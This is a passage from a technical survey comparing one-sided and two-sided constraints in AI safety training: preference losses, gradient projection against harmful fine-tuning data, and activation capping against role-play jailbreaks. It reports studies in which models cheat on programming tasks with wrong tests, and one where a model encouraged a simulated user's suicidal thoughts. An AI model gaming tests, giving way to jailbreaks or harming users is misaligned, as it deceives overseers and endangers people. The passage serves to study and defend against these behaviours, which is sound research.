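The right form of constraint therefore depends on why the developer wants the model to forget. Someone who asks a company to delete a biography may not want anyone to know that the model ever held it, which calls for a two-sided target at the retrained model's level. If the forget set contains instructions for making a weapon, a visible gap in the model's knowledge does less harm than instructions an attacker can restore with 20 examples, so a one-sided loss that pushes the probability below the reference makes more sense. In both cases the developer has to estimate the reference, since a company that already had a retrained model would usually just use it.

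### Preference training: three ways to treat a gap

NPO is a modified form of DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Each pair has a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Let

δ = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)

be the model's preference for the better answer, δ_ref the same quantity for the reference model, and u = δ − δ_ref the improvement. DPO minimizes

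−log σ(βu)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Leaving out the preferred answer and doubling the loss, after dividing by β, gives NPO.

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) instead uses a hinge loss, max(c − δ, 0), which is zero once the preference δ reaches a margin c. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss, (u − t)², where t is the target for the improvement u. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two answers apart when β = 1, c = t = 2 and the reference model gives both answers the same probability.

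| Gap between the answers | DPO | SLiC | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0 | −6 |

DPO's push to widen the gap between two answers weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero. If 70% of raters preferred one answer and 30% the other, the opposing pushes would balance at βu = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But if a dataset contains each pair only once, with a single label, nothing opposes the push and the gap can keep growing. IPO prevents this by pulling the gap back once it exceeds the target.

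The reference value matters here too. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO can lower its loss while the model still prefers the rejected answer. Suppose the reference model strongly prefers the wrong answer, with δ_ref = −5. Once training raises δ to −1, the improvement u is 4 and DPO's push has dropped from 0.5 to 0.018, yet the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one. IPO with a target of 2 does worse, because it settles at δ = −3, where the rejected answer is 20 times as likely. SLiC measures its margin from zero instead of from the reference model, so it keeps pushing until δ reaches 2. The paper's remedy adds a constraint to the training objective that requires the preferred answer to be more likely than the rejected one.

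### When the preferred answer falls too

All three losses depend on the difference between two log-probabilities, so training can reduce them while making both answers less likely. Suppose both answers start at a log-probability of −10, and training moves the preferred one to −12 and the rejected one to −20. The gap grows from 0 to 8 and DPO's loss is almost zero, but the preferred answer is now about seven times less likely. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which nobody has rated. Yang and colleagues cite work by Fisch and colleagues in which DPO's implied rewards tended toward infinity, often leaving even preferred answers with almost no probability.

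This happens when the two answers have much in common. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of their log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the weights along g_w − g_l, so for a small step the preferred answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

g_w · g_w − g_w · g_l

If g_w · g_l is larger than g_w · g_w, the preferred answer becomes less likely. For example, with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 1 and that of the rejected answer falls by 3. The gap still grows by 2, so the loss falls. This is most likely to happen with pairs that differ in only a few words, because most changes that make one answer less likely also make the other less likely.

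Stopping at a margin limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because the probabilities of both answers can fall before the gap between them reaches the margin. SLiC partly guards against this by adding ordinary training on a good answer. IPO can make things worse when the gap exceeds its target, because it then narrows the gap by pushing the preferred answer's probability down and the rejected answer's up.

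DPO-Positive adds a one-sided term for the preferred answer alone:

−log σ(β(u − λ max(log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π(y_w|x), 0)))

The hinge is zero when the preferred answer is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. In the example where its log-probability fell from −10 to −12, the hinge is 2. With λ = 5 and β = 1, the quantity inside σ drops from 8 to −2, and the loss rises from almost zero to 2.13. While the hinge is above zero, it multiplies the upward push on the preferred answer by 1 + λ, or 6. With the gradients above, the preferred answer's change is then proportional to 6 − 2 = 4, so its probability rises again. A smaller λ might not be enough, because the hinge term is a penalty and not a strict limit. A squared penalty on the same change would also resist increases in the preferred answer's probability, which training is meant to produce.

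## Projecting gradients: removing only the harmful part or the whole component

Most of the methods so far add a term to the loss and update the model with the combined gradient. A developer can instead edit the task gradient before each step, as Azarbal and colleagues did in their experiment on common divisors.

Let g be the gradient of the task loss and s the gradient of a safety loss, measured on examples such as harmful requests paired with refusals. A step of size η moves the weights by −ηg, so to first order it lowers the safety loss by η(g·s). If g·s is negative, the gradients conflict and the step raises the safety loss. A two-sided rule always removes the component of g along s:

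g′ = g − (g·s / s·s) s

A one-sided rule removes it only when the gradients conflict:

g′ = g − (min(g·s, 0) / s·s) s

Both rules edit changes to the weights, unlike projections of a model's activations, which a later section covers.

### One step under each rule

Suppose s = (1, 0). The table shows how much each loss falls per unit of step size. A negative number means the loss rises.

| Task gradient | Rule | Gradient used | Fall in task loss | Fall in safety loss |
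|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | None | (−2, 1) | 5 | −2 |
| (−2, 1) | Either rule | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | One-sided | (2, 1) | 5 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | Two-sided | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The one-sided and two-sided rules differ only when the gradients don't conflict, in which case the two-sided rule loses four-fifths of the progress on the task and all of the safety gain.

Each rule picks the vector g′ closest to g that meets a constraint, either g′·s ≥ 0 or g′·s = 0. To get g′, it adds a multiple of s to g, and the coefficient of s is a Lagrange multiplier. For the task gradient (2, 1), the multiplier is −2 under the equality constraint and zero under the inequality constraint.

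The reference value here is the safety loss just before each step, so it changes as the model trains. If one step lowers the safety loss from 1.0 to 0.8, the one-sided rule is meant to stop the next step from raising it to 0.9. A hinge with a fixed reference of 1.0 would allow that rise.

### Origins in continual learning

Both rules come from continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed a one-sided rule, GEM. It stores some examples from each earlier task k, computes their gradient gₖ, and finds the vector closest to g that satisfies

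g′·gₖ ≥ 0 for every earlier task k

The researchers chose inequalities so that learning a new task could also improve old ones. They measured this as backward transfer, the change in accuracy on each earlier task from the end of its own training to the end of all training, averaged over those tasks. The table shows results for 20 handwritten-digit recognition tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. EWC, a two-sided method, penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

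| Method | One pass through the data | Two passes | Five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| EWC | −0.19 | −0.17 | −0.11 |
| GEM | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

After one pass, GEM raised accuracy on earlier tasks by five percentage points. But Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also added a constant to the multipliers to favor such gains, so the inequality constraint may not explain all of the improvement.

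A-GEM, a version of GEM that needs less computation, combines the earlier tasks into a single gradient, which gives the one-sided formula above. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) argues that GEM makes too little use of its stored examples, because it only prevents their loss from rising and never trains to lower it. PCGrad, a 2020 method for learning several tasks at once, applies the same test to each pair of tasks and can change both gradients.

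Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) always removes the component. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, protect the network's outputs instead of its losses, because the gradient of the loss is almost zero on examples the network already handles well. For each stored example, they compute the gradient of the correct answer's logit. They make these gradients perpendicular to one another, giving directions v₁, v₂ and so on, and use

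g′ = g − Σᵢ (g·vᵢ / vᵢ·vᵢ) vᵢ

The directions must be made perpendicular for the formula to work. If the list contained (1, 0) twice, the formula would subtract that component twice and turn (2, 1) into (−2, 1), reversing the component instead of removing it.

The table shows accuracy on the first of five digit tasks after training on all five.

| Tasks | OGD | A-GEM | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|
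| Pixels shuffled | 79.5% | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| Digits rotated | 75.6% | 72.6% | 62.9% |
| Two digits per task | 98.6% | 92.9% | 88.2% |

Neither rule was consistently better. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of sidedness, because A-GEM stored 200 examples and used one average gradient, while OGD stored 200 separate gradient directions. Storing that many gradients is impractical for a large model, since it would take 1.4 trillion numbers for one with 7 billion weights.

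### Conflict tests in safe fine-tuning

Companies that fine-tune models on customers' data can't be sure the data is harmless. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) apply the one-sided rule to this problem in *SafeGrad*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 examples, mostly movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, and used 100 safety examples to protect the model. As the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 25%, the rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts rose from 34.9% to 53.8% without a defense. With SafeInstr, which simply mixes safe examples into the data, it rose from 3.1% to 37.5%. With SafeGrad, it stayed between 3.3% and 4.4%. Average accuracy on the reviews was 93.71% with SafeGrad and 94.29% without a defense.

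The gradients were nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.02 on harmless data, −0.05 when 25% of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. To first order, a projection reduces task progress by a fraction equal to the squared cosine. That reduction is 80% in the vector example, but only 2.6% at a cosine of −0.16 and 0.04% at 0.02. If these averages are typical, always removing the component would have reduced task progress only slightly in this setting.

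SafeGrad also adds the safety gradient to the edited task gradient, so its results don't come from projection alone. With s = (1, 0) and the conflicting task gradient (−2, 1), the possible combinations have quite different effects:

| Gradients added together | Sum | Fall in task loss | Fall in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unedited | (−1, 1) | 3 | −1 |
| Task gradient projected (SafeGrad) | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
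| Both projected (PCGrad) | (0.2, 1.4) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Safety gradient projected | (−1.8, 1.4) | 5 | −1.8 |

SafeGrad's step protects safety but raises the task loss here, because the added safety gradient opposes the task. *NeuronGuard* (2026) picks one of the two gradients at random and projects only that one, to avoid favoring either objective. If it then adds the two with equal weight, half of its steps in this example would match the one in the last row, which raises the safety loss.

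The test that comes closest to isolating the effect of SafeGrad's projection uses 20% harmful data and an ordinary loss on the safety examples. In that test, 11.7% of answers were unsafe, compared with 32.7% for SafeInstr, though SafeGrad also gives the safety examples more weight. Replacing the ordinary loss with a KL divergence from the original model reduced the rate to 4.4%. But a step that makes the model safer than the original can then also count as a conflict under the projection rule, because a KL penalty is two-sided.

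### SPARD's test against a fixed limit

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, test the level of the safety loss instead of the angle between gradients. Their method takes an ordinary task step to new weights θ⁺ and measures the safety loss L there. If L is at most a limit τ, it keeps θ⁺. Otherwise it moves to

θ⁺ − α s, where α = min((L − τ) / s·s, η_safe)

Here s is the safety gradient at θ⁺, and η_safe caps the correction. With τ = 0.2, a step that raises the safety loss from 0.10 to 0.12 goes through unchanged, while a step that lowers it from 0.30 to 0.28 triggers a correction. SafeGrad would edit only the first step, because the second passes its conflict test.

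Without the cap, the correction would bring the loss back to the limit τ to first order, avoiding the finite-penalty bias of a squared hinge. Chen and colleagues set the cap to the fine-tuning learning rate, 0.00005, so when the loss is 0.3 above the limit, the cap applies unless s·s exceeds 6,000. When the cap applies, the correction is the same as a gradient step on the hinge max(L − τ, 0). Removing the cap cut successful attacks from 9.45% to 5.03% but lowered accuracy in mathematics from 85.77% to 81.92%.

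They trained two models on school mathematics, adding harmful examples equal to 10% of the data. The table shows averages over four sources of harmful examples. SPARD's safety examples amounted to 3% of the fine-tuning data.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: attacks succeeding | Qwen2.5-7B: math | Llama 3.2 3B: attacks succeeding | Llama 3.2 3B: math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.02% | 77.71% | 30.60% | 62.32% |
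| No defense | 87.93% | 86.77% | 91.36% | 72.27% |
| SafeInstr | 73.59% | 86.28% | 82.01% | 72.21% |
| Lisa | 19.12% | 78.45% | 24.19% | 65.03% |
| SafeGrad | 30.18% | 85.71% | 71.77% | 64.29% |
| SPARD | 9.45% | 85.77% | 12.09% | 71.23% |

Lisa alternates between task data and safety data while penalizing weight drift in any direction. On Qwen, it preserved the original model's safety but also held math performance close to the original level, as expected of a two-sided constraint. SPARD made both models safer than at the start, which a strict enough fixed limit can do. It added 8.1% to training time, compared with 54.2% for SafeGrad.

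SPARD also selects safety examples that are varied and similar to the task data. With random examples instead, 15.85% of attacks on Qwen succeeded under the same projection. This is still about half of SafeGrad's rate, but the methods differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the fixed limit alone.

### Protecting general ability during safety training

Projection can also protect a model's abilities from safety training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute gradients on small sets of helpfulness and truthfulness examples, and always remove the components along those gradients from the safety gradient. They prove that the result is the direction that lowers the safety loss fastest while leaving the protected losses unchanged to first order. Letting the protected losses fall as well would allow more directions, so the steepest one would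 lower the safety loss at least as fast. The researchers did not test this one-sided version.

Two stages of ordinary safety training raised Qwen2.5-7B's safety score on StrongREJECT from 44.83 to 95.53 but lowered its instruction-following score from 64.33 to 51.94. With projection, the scores were 97.14 and 63.96. On Llama 3.1 8B, projection recovered part of the lost instruction-following ability, but safety was lower. The instruction-following score was 57.67 with projection and 43.25 without it, while the safety score was 94.48 with projection and 99.87 without it.

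*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) applies projection to reinforcement learning and always removes the whole gradient component, not only the harmful part. It presents projection as better than a KL penalty, which conflicts with the safety objective.

### Noisy gradients

A safety gradient computed on a few examples is only an estimate, and when the true gradients are almost perpendicular, a small error can flip the sign of g·s. Suppose the true safety gradient is (1, 0) and the task gradient is (0.1, 1), so there is no real conflict. Half of the batches give an estimate of (1, 0.5) and half give (1, −0.5):

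| Estimated safety gradient | One-sided rule | Two-sided rule |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (0.1, 1) | (−0.38, 0.76) |
| (1, −0.5) | (0.42, 0.84) | (0.42, 0.84) |
| Average | (0.26, 0.92) | (0.02, 0.80) |

The first number in each pair is the true fall in the safety loss. The one-sided rule acts only on some steps, but whenever it acts it adds some of the estimated safety gradient, so on average the noise pushes the model toward safety. The two-sided rule sometimes subtracts some of that gradient instead, and with the estimate (1, 0.5) this turns a harmless step into one that raises the true safety loss.

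Yi and colleagues found that the cosine stayed negative throughout training with 25% harmful data, so sign changes were probably not a serious problem there. They are more likely on harmless data, where the average cosine was 0.02, close to zero. SPARD computes its safety loss on one example at a time, so the result of its test can also change from step to step.

### Harm that accumulates

Both rules use only the slope of the safety loss and ignore its curvature. Suppose the safety loss is x + ½y², and the task pushes y from 0 to 1 in 100 steps of 0.01. The safety gradient starts at (1, 0), so movement in y looks harmless. A rule that keeps using this gradient lets the safety loss rise by 0.5. If the developer recomputes the gradient at every step and removes any conflict, 100 steps of the same length raise the loss by at most 0.005.

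Experiments by Sun and colleagues show that projection works less well when the gradient is old. In one stage of training, updating the protected directions every five steps gave a score of 3.35 on a test of factual questions. Computing them only once gave 1.50, slightly below the 1.57 from training without projection.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even if the first updates are perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety, the curvature of the task loss gradually bends training toward them. The paper proves that, under its conditions, the safety loss grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the damage by 16. This is a strong objection to methods that fix the directions at the start, but a weaker one to methods that keep measuring the safety loss itself.

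Training examples whose gradients initially conflict little with safety can still make a model less safe. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless examples. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 76.2% with random examples, and to 52.7% with the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. They selected the examples before training, so the experiment doesn't test projection at every step. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, the rate was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000.

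SPARD's fixed limit can catch such a gradual rise, because it doesn't reset the reference after each step.

### Small safety datasets

A few safety examples can be enough if they are informative. With ten examples, 4.6% of answers were unsafe under SafeGrad's KL loss, compared with 31.5% under the ordinary loss. The KL loss uses the original model's probabilities for every possible token, so each example provides more information.

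What the safety examples cover can matter more than how many there are. When Chen and colleagues chose examples unlike the task data, 58.82% of attacks succeeded despite SPARD's projection. The rate fell to 16.51% when they selected for similarity alone, and to 9.45% when they selected for both similarity and variety.

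## Editing activations while the model runs: adding, removing and capping

Gradient projection changes what a model learns. A developer can apply the same geometry to a finished model by editing its activations as it runs. Developers can also make these edits during training, but in this section the weights stay fixed.

### Finding a direction from contrasting examples

Developers usually find a trait direction the way Zhu and colleagues found theirs for safety, by averaging the differences between paired activations. Let h⁺ and h⁻ be one layer's activations for two texts that differ in one trait, such as a flattering and an honest answer to the same question. With N pairs, the direction is

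v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Averaging the differences tends to cancel whatever varies from pair to pair and keep what the pairs have in common. For example, differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0). *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used between 204 and 900 pairs for each trait. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) combined 100 instructions with 100 refusing or compliant openings to make 10,000 pairs, then took the direction along which the activations varied most instead of averaging.

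An unrelated difference can also end up in the direction if most of the pairs share it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for cheating on programming tasks. They computed one vector by comparing the moments when a model decided to cheat with the rest of its reasoning, and a second by doing the same for the moments when it declined to cheat. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35, probably because both decisions tend to come just before the model stops reasoning and acts. They scaled the vectors to equal length and subtracted one from the other, which removed the part the vectors shared.

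### Three edits and three inputs

Let v now have length 1, and let p = v·h be the projection of the activations h onto v, where a higher p means more of the trait. The table shows the effects of three edits on inputs with projections of −1, 0.5 and 3.

| Edit | New activations | p = −1 | p = 0.5 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 2 | h − 2v | −3 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Ablation | h − pv | 0 | 0 | 0 |
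| Cap at 1 | h − max(p − 1, 0)v | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Subtraction shifts every input's value by the same amount, including the one that showed the least of the trait. Ablation lowers the third input's value by 3 but raises the first's by 1, which moves it toward the trait. The cap changes only the third input's value.

Ablation therefore imposes an equality constraint, and the cap imposes an inequality constraint. Each returns the vector closest to h that meets its constraint, as the two gradient rules do for the gradient. But a cap has a one-sided effect only if some inputs lie below it. A cap at −2 would move all three inputs to −2, as a two-sided clamp at that value would.

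Both edits enforce their constraints exactly, so neither needs a penalty weight. But each constraint holds only at the layer where the developer applies the edit, and later layers can restore what the edit removed. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore ablates its direction at each block's input, each block's middle and the final output. As a control, it ablates a direction that failed validation, to check whether merely disturbing the model changes its behavior.

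### What a projection of zero means

Ablation treats a projection of zero as the absence of the trait. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that this is often wrong, because typical activations lie far from zero. Suppose the average projection is −4 for ordinary text and 1 for text that shows the trait. Ablation sets both averages to 0, which moves ordinary text four-fifths of the way to the trait.

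Their correction measures from p₀, the average projection over examples without the trait:

h − (p − p₀)v

In this example, every input would end at −4. Plain ablation made one recurrent network produce strings of nonsense, but with the corrected version it produced coherent text. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, trace a similar problem to directions that overlap with the average activation of ordinary text. Removing the overlap cut collapsed outputs from 50% to 1% in one model.

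Ablation is still two-sided with a better zero point, because roughly half of ordinary inputs lie below their average and the corrected version pulls them up to it. A cap needs a reference near the upper end of the ordinary range. A cap at the 95th percentile of projections on ordinary text changes 5% of that text, whereas a cap at the average changes about half.

### Capping along the Assistant Axis

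Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied capping to a broad trait, how closely a chatbot keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant. They prompted three open models to play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and kept the responses that fitted the role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the model's default persona minus the average over the characters it fully played. It points toward the wanted end, so the edit sets a minimum:

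h ← h − min(p − τ, 0)v

If p is below τ, the edit raises it to τ. Otherwise it does nothing.

To choose τ, Lu and colleagues collected 912,000 responses, some in the default persona and some in character, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections. The 25th percentile best balanced preventing harm and preserving ability. They report that it is also close to the average projection of a default response. If so, the edit probably changes many ordinary responses, although Anthropic describes it in a summary of the work as acting only outside the normal range.

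Capping had to cover more than one layer, and the best settings covered 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without any edit, they succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The same requests without a jailbreak got harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Even with a 60% reduction from those starting rates, between 26% and 35% of the attacks would still succeed.

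Lu and colleagues picked the layers and threshold using these same tests, so results on new prompts might be somewhat worse. They also replayed several long conversations with the chosen settings. In one, Llama had encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, but with capping it identified them as signs of serious distress.

The axis measures resemblance to the assistant persona, which is only loosely related to harm. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The edit restricts both, and would most likely reduce performance in fiction and role-play, which none of the four benchmarks was designed to test.

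### Capping compared with constant steering

Lu and colleagues tested constant steering, which adds a fixed vector to every input. Steering toward the assistant also reduced harmful responses, though some models refused slightly more often. Anthropic considers capping similarly effective and less likely to harm the model's abilities.

Meek and colleagues compared the two edits on both outcomes, using the same direction and layer of Qwen3.5-27B. They gave the model 30 programming tasks with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and the original tasks to measure its ability. Each rate comes from 60 runs. An honest submission is a genuine attempt at a task with wrong tests.

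| Edit | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Subtract 2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Subtract 4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Subtract 8 | 0% | 77% | 70% |

Capping did not clearly outperform subtraction. The 90% confidence interval for a solve rate of 75% runs from 65% to 83%, so the differences in the last column could all be due to chance. Meek and colleagues prefer capping in principle because it makes smaller changes to fewer tokens and has more predictable effects. Those advantages could matter in more varied use. Written rules against cheating in the prompt did as well as either edit, with 2% cheating and 77% of original tasks solved, but one sentence from the user telling the model to disregard the rules undid most of that benefit.

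On 309 prompts outside programming, the unedited model cheated 42% of the time, and 4% of its answers were degenerate (broken or unusable). Constant addition at one strength reduced cheating to 12%, with 6% degenerate answers, while the strongest cap reduced it to 18%, with 8% degenerate answers. Each method used its own trained vector, so the comparison is less direct. Meek and colleagues trained both vectors with a squared hinge on each example's loss to keep training from making the model incoherent on some examples.

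A different drawback of two-sided clamps is that they can cause repetitive output. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) studies models that keep reasoning when set to answer without it. Clamping every token to the same projection preserved more accuracy than a constant shift of the same average size, but caused more degenerate repetition. The paper attributes the repetition to the loss of normal variation between tokens. A cap would preserve the variation below its threshold, though a very low cap would remove most of it.

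### Steering only selected inputs

Constant steering toward refusal makes a model refuse harmless requests too. When Lee and colleagues applied it to a small Qwen model, the model refused to name two countries that use the euro. Their method, conditional activation steering, adds a refusal vector w of strength α only when the activations resemble a second vector, c:

h ← h + αw if sim(h, c) > θ, and h otherwise

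They extracted c by contrasting 4,050 harmful prompts with harmless ones. Once the prompt or the response passes the threshold θ, the method adds w to every later token. With this condition, the model answered the question about the euro but listed the European Union as a country.

The similarity here is the cosine between h and its projection onto c, which equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. An input with a cosine of −0.6 therefore passes a threshold of 0.5 just as one with 0.6 does, so the formula cannot distinguish harmful prompts from their opposite. This may rarely matter in practice, because activations tend to cluster on one side of zero.

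A switch of this kind also differs from a cap in how much it changes an input. Suppose the switch subtracts 2 whenever p exceeds 1. An input at 3 ends at 1, as it would under a cap at 1. But an input at 1.2 ends at −0.8 while an input at 0.9 is unchanged, so the input that showed more of the trait ends with much less of it than the other. The cap avoids this jump because it lowers the input at 1.2 only to 1.

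Raising the threshold for steering reduces the damage but also loses some of the benefit. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the model gives a steered answer only if a question scores above a chosen percentile of the scores on questions where steering does damage. In a Llama model, raising this from the 75th to the 90th percentile cut the damage from 63% to 41% of its full size, but also cut the benefit from 91% to 70%. The tradeoff was better in a Qwen model, where the damage fell from 64% to 36% and the benefit only from 95% to 86%.

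### Clamping sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any input. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives the two steps:

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first step computes the features a, and the second reconstructs the activations. The W and b terms are learned, and σ is a function that usually sets negative values to zero. To steer the model, a developer picks a feature aᵢ linked to the trait, sets it to a value c, and passes the reconstruction on to the next part of the model, as *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes. Changing aᵢ to c adds (c − aᵢ) times the feature's column of W_dec to the reconstruction.

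If features cannot be negative, a value of zero means the feature is inactive, so zero is a more natural reference than it is for a projection. Suppose a feature has values of 0, 0.5 and 3 on three inputs. Clamping it to 0 lowers the last two values and raises none, so the edit is one-sided. Clamping it to 1 is two-sided, because it raises the first two values and lowers the third. A cap at 1 would only lower the third.

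The reconstruction is imperfect, so replacing h with ĥ slightly changes the activations on every input, even when the clamp leaves the feature's value unchanged. A developer can avoid this by adding only the change, (c − aᵢ) times the column, to the original activations.

Steering also depends on choosing the right feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* distinguishes features that respond to the input from those that affect the output, and attributes some earlier poor results to the choice of feature. Changing one feature can disturb others. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) finds that simple statistics can help predict these effects, but the useful statistics differ between models and sets of features.

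### Too much steering, and traits with two bad ends

Strong steering can damage unrelated abilities. Raj applied constant steering to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, pushing each of seven traits up and down, which gave 56 combinations of model, trait and direction. For each combination, Raj chose the most effective strength that kept the estimated performance loss on three benchmarks within a set limit, then repeated the tests on new questions.

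| Allowed loss of accuracy | Combinations with a usable strength | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

The numbers in the first row may be low partly because Raj counted a strength as safe only if the whole confidence interval stayed within the budget. Other skills could still decline because only three benchmarks were protected. With the three-point budget, accuracy on school mathematics fell by an average of 10.24 points, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. In 12 of 288 sets of open-ended answers, at least one answer never ended. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 8B.

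Constant steering can also backfire on some inputs. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) links this to parts of the steering vector where tiny changes cause large, erratic changes in behavior. Removing those parts typically reduced the curvature of the response to steering to about a quarter of its original value and shortened the vector by less than 3%.

Steering a model away from a bad trait doesn't always reduce that trait. Raj had another model score open-ended answers from 0 to 4 for each trait. Steering changed sycophancy as intended, with the average score falling from 2.29 to 1.35 when steered down and rising to 2.77 when steered up. But hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both directions. Subtraction further lowers projections that are already low, which a one-sided cap would leave unchanged.

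Refusal is unwanted at both ends, so one option is to hold its projection within a tolerance band:

p ← min(max(p, τ_low), τ_high)

With limits of 0 and 1, the projections −1, 0.5 and 3 become 0, 0.5 and 1. None of these experiments tested a band, and for refusal a single band would probably work poorly. Requests for a cake recipe and a bomb recipe need different projections, so a band wide enough for both would constrain neither. It would make more sense to use a condition vector to separate the requests, then set a minimum projection for the harmful ones and a maximum for the rest.

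## Training with an internal direction penalized, removed or supplied

A developer can also intervene on a trait's direction during fine-tuning, to let the model learn its task while keeping the trait out of the weights. The finished model then runs without any edit. One method penalizes movement along the direction. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the direction from the activations throughout training. Preventative steering adds the unwanted trait's vector during training, so that fine-tuning shifts the weights less toward producing the trait.

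The earlier example with a task loss of ½(x − a)² shows how these methods differ. Here x is the projection that the model's own weights produce. It starts at 0, and higher values mean more of the trait. Some training data favor the trait (a = 2) and some favor its opposite (a = −2). Ablation replaces x with 0 in the task loss, and steering at strength s replaces it with x + s. The last two columns give the value of x after training ends and the developer removes the edit.

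| Method | Loss during training | x when a = 2 | x when a = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ½(x − a)² | 2 | −2 |
| Squared penalty | ½(x − a)² + ½·3x² | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Squared hinge | ½(x − a)² + ½·3 max(x, 0)² | 0.5 | −2 |
| Ablation | ½(0 − a)² | 0 | 0 |
| Adding the vector, s = 3 | ½(x + 3 − a)² | −1 | −5 |
| Subtracting the vector, s = −3 | ½(x − 3 − a)² | 5 | 1 |

The squared penalty and ablation are both two-sided, because they also hold back the improvement at a = −2. Unlike the penalty, ablation doesn't pull x toward a reference. It removes the reason for x to move, but it doesn't counteract another part of training that moves x.

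Preventative steering is not a constraint of either kind. Expanding its loss gives

½(x + s − a)² = ½(x − a)² + sx + constant

The extra term is the linear penalty from the earlier comparison, with weight s, so steering acts as an unbounded push. It lowers x by s whether or not the data favor the trait. Subtracting the vector reverses the sign of the penalty and rewards the trait. The example leaves out the many other directions in which a real network can fit its data, and these cause several of the failures below.

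### The Safety-Direction Penalty

The two-sided penalty of Zhu and colleagues measures a displacement for each layer ℓ in a chosen set M:

d_ℓ = (h_ℓ − h_ℓ,base) · S_ℓ

The two h terms are the activations of the model in training and of the original model, and S_ℓ is that layer's safety direction, with length 1. Training minimizes

task loss + (γ / |M|) Σ d_ℓ²

where |M| is the number of layers and γ is the weight, 0.5 in the main experiments. The penalty's gradient with respect to h_ℓ is

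(2γ / |M|) d_ℓ S_ℓ

With five layers, a displacement of −7 produces a push of 1.4 toward refusal, and a displacement of +7 produces an equal push away from it. The penalty does not apply to movement in any other direction.

At each training step, the method runs a reasoning example through the model with and without its LoRA weights and compares the activations. The training doesn't use harmful prompts, but Zhu and colleagues used them beforehand to find the safety directions and to pick layers whose activations had changed more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. They reported results on the same 300 harmful prompts they used to pick the layers, so the penalty might do somewhat worse on new prompts.

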